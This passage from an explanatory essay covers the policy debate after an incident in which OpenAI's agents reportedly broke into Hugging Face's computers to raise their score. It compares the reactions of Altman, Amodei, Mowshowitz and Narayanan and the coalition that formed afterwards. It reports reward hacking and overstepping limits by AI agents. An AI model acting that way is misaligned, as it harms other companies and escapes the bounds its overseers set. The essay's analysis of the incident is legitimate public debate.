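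Critics and safety advocates also argue about how to describe the incidents. Glyn Moody objects to the word "rogue" because he thinks it treats software as a person and obscures more important issues. This resembles the 2023 complaint about "powerful digital minds". Dropping the disputed word, as in Chalmers's method of elimination, removes part of the dispute, since both sides can agree that software OpenAI built and ran broke into another company's computers. They may still disagree about why this happened. If OpenAI was careless with its test environment, stricter security and liability for damage look like the right response. If nobody yet knows how to train agents that stay within their instructions, careful security may not be enough.

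These explanations are compatible, and so are the policies. Amodei thinks that companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but that liability alone isn't enough. A critic who blames negligence could support the liability part of his proposal.

Even with an audit rule, people would still disagree about whose problems come first. A committee with time for one AI bill might have to choose between putting evaluators in frontier companies and protecting workers who are fired by software. People who prioritize those with the least power may choose the workers even if they think extinction is possible. Someone who thinks everyone might die within a few years will probably choose the evaluators. The committee couldn't decide between them by counting grants and hearings.

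Safety advocates have sometimes responded to criticism by widening their agenda. Critics accused the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter of neglecting workers and corporate power. In March 2026, the institute announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which opposes using AI to replace people in more and more roles and to concentrate power in unaccountable institutions. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and the Congress of Christian Leaders. One supporter, the Project Liberty Institute, said the provisions on liability and competition still needed work before they could become policy.

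The attack on Hugging Face seems to have helped this coalition. The writer Jasmine Sun recalled on ChinaTalk that many people on the left had distrusted safety advocates because they seemed to belong to the same Silicon Valley circle as the companies. She thought the incidents had since brought them together with a public already angry about data centers. But unions and politicians can't speak for AI ethics researchers, and Salvaggio was still questioning METR's independence months after the attack.

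### What the incidents changed

Some people wrote down their views both before and after the summer, which makes it possible to see what moved.

| Person | Earlier position | Later position | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | A leading advocate of faster AI, as Axios describes him | Thinks the world may have to pace AI; promised access for evaluators | OpenAI continues to build and release stronger models |
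| Amodei | In June, wanted required tests, published risk reports and independent evaluation | Wants slower progress, evaluators inside companies and legal speed limits | Rejects a pause |
| Mowshowitz | Thought it premature to slow everyone down, but wanted companies that failed safety requirements to pause | Thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix its models | Wants governments to prepare for coordinated action |
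| Narayanan | In May, opposed most restrictions on access and preferred resilience | In September, favored closed-loop self-improvement as a target for regulation | Doubts that an intelligence explosion is coming |

Altman's change is the easiest to connect to the incidents. He told interviewers that the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios, and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Engadget reports that OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the safeguards in its frontier AI laws.

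Amodei's change has more than one cause. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed going beyond California's law by requiring frontier developers to hire at least one independent evaluator. Engadget reports that Anthropic had also called for a slowdown earlier in the year. In September Amodei cited both faster progress and the attack as reasons, so the incidents probably strengthened a view he was already moving toward.

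Narayanan wrote his note in response to Anthropic's data on automated research, and he didn't mention the attack. His support for regulating a closed loop may not be a change of position, because in May he objected to different measures.

An agent that breaks into a company to raise its score shows that present training methods can go badly wrong, but it doesn't show whether AI research will accelerate without limit or whether researchers can fix the problem in time. The incidents also didn't persuade Trump to accept a slowdown or Amodei to accept a pause. The 235 companies published their defense of open weights three days after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, later added its name.
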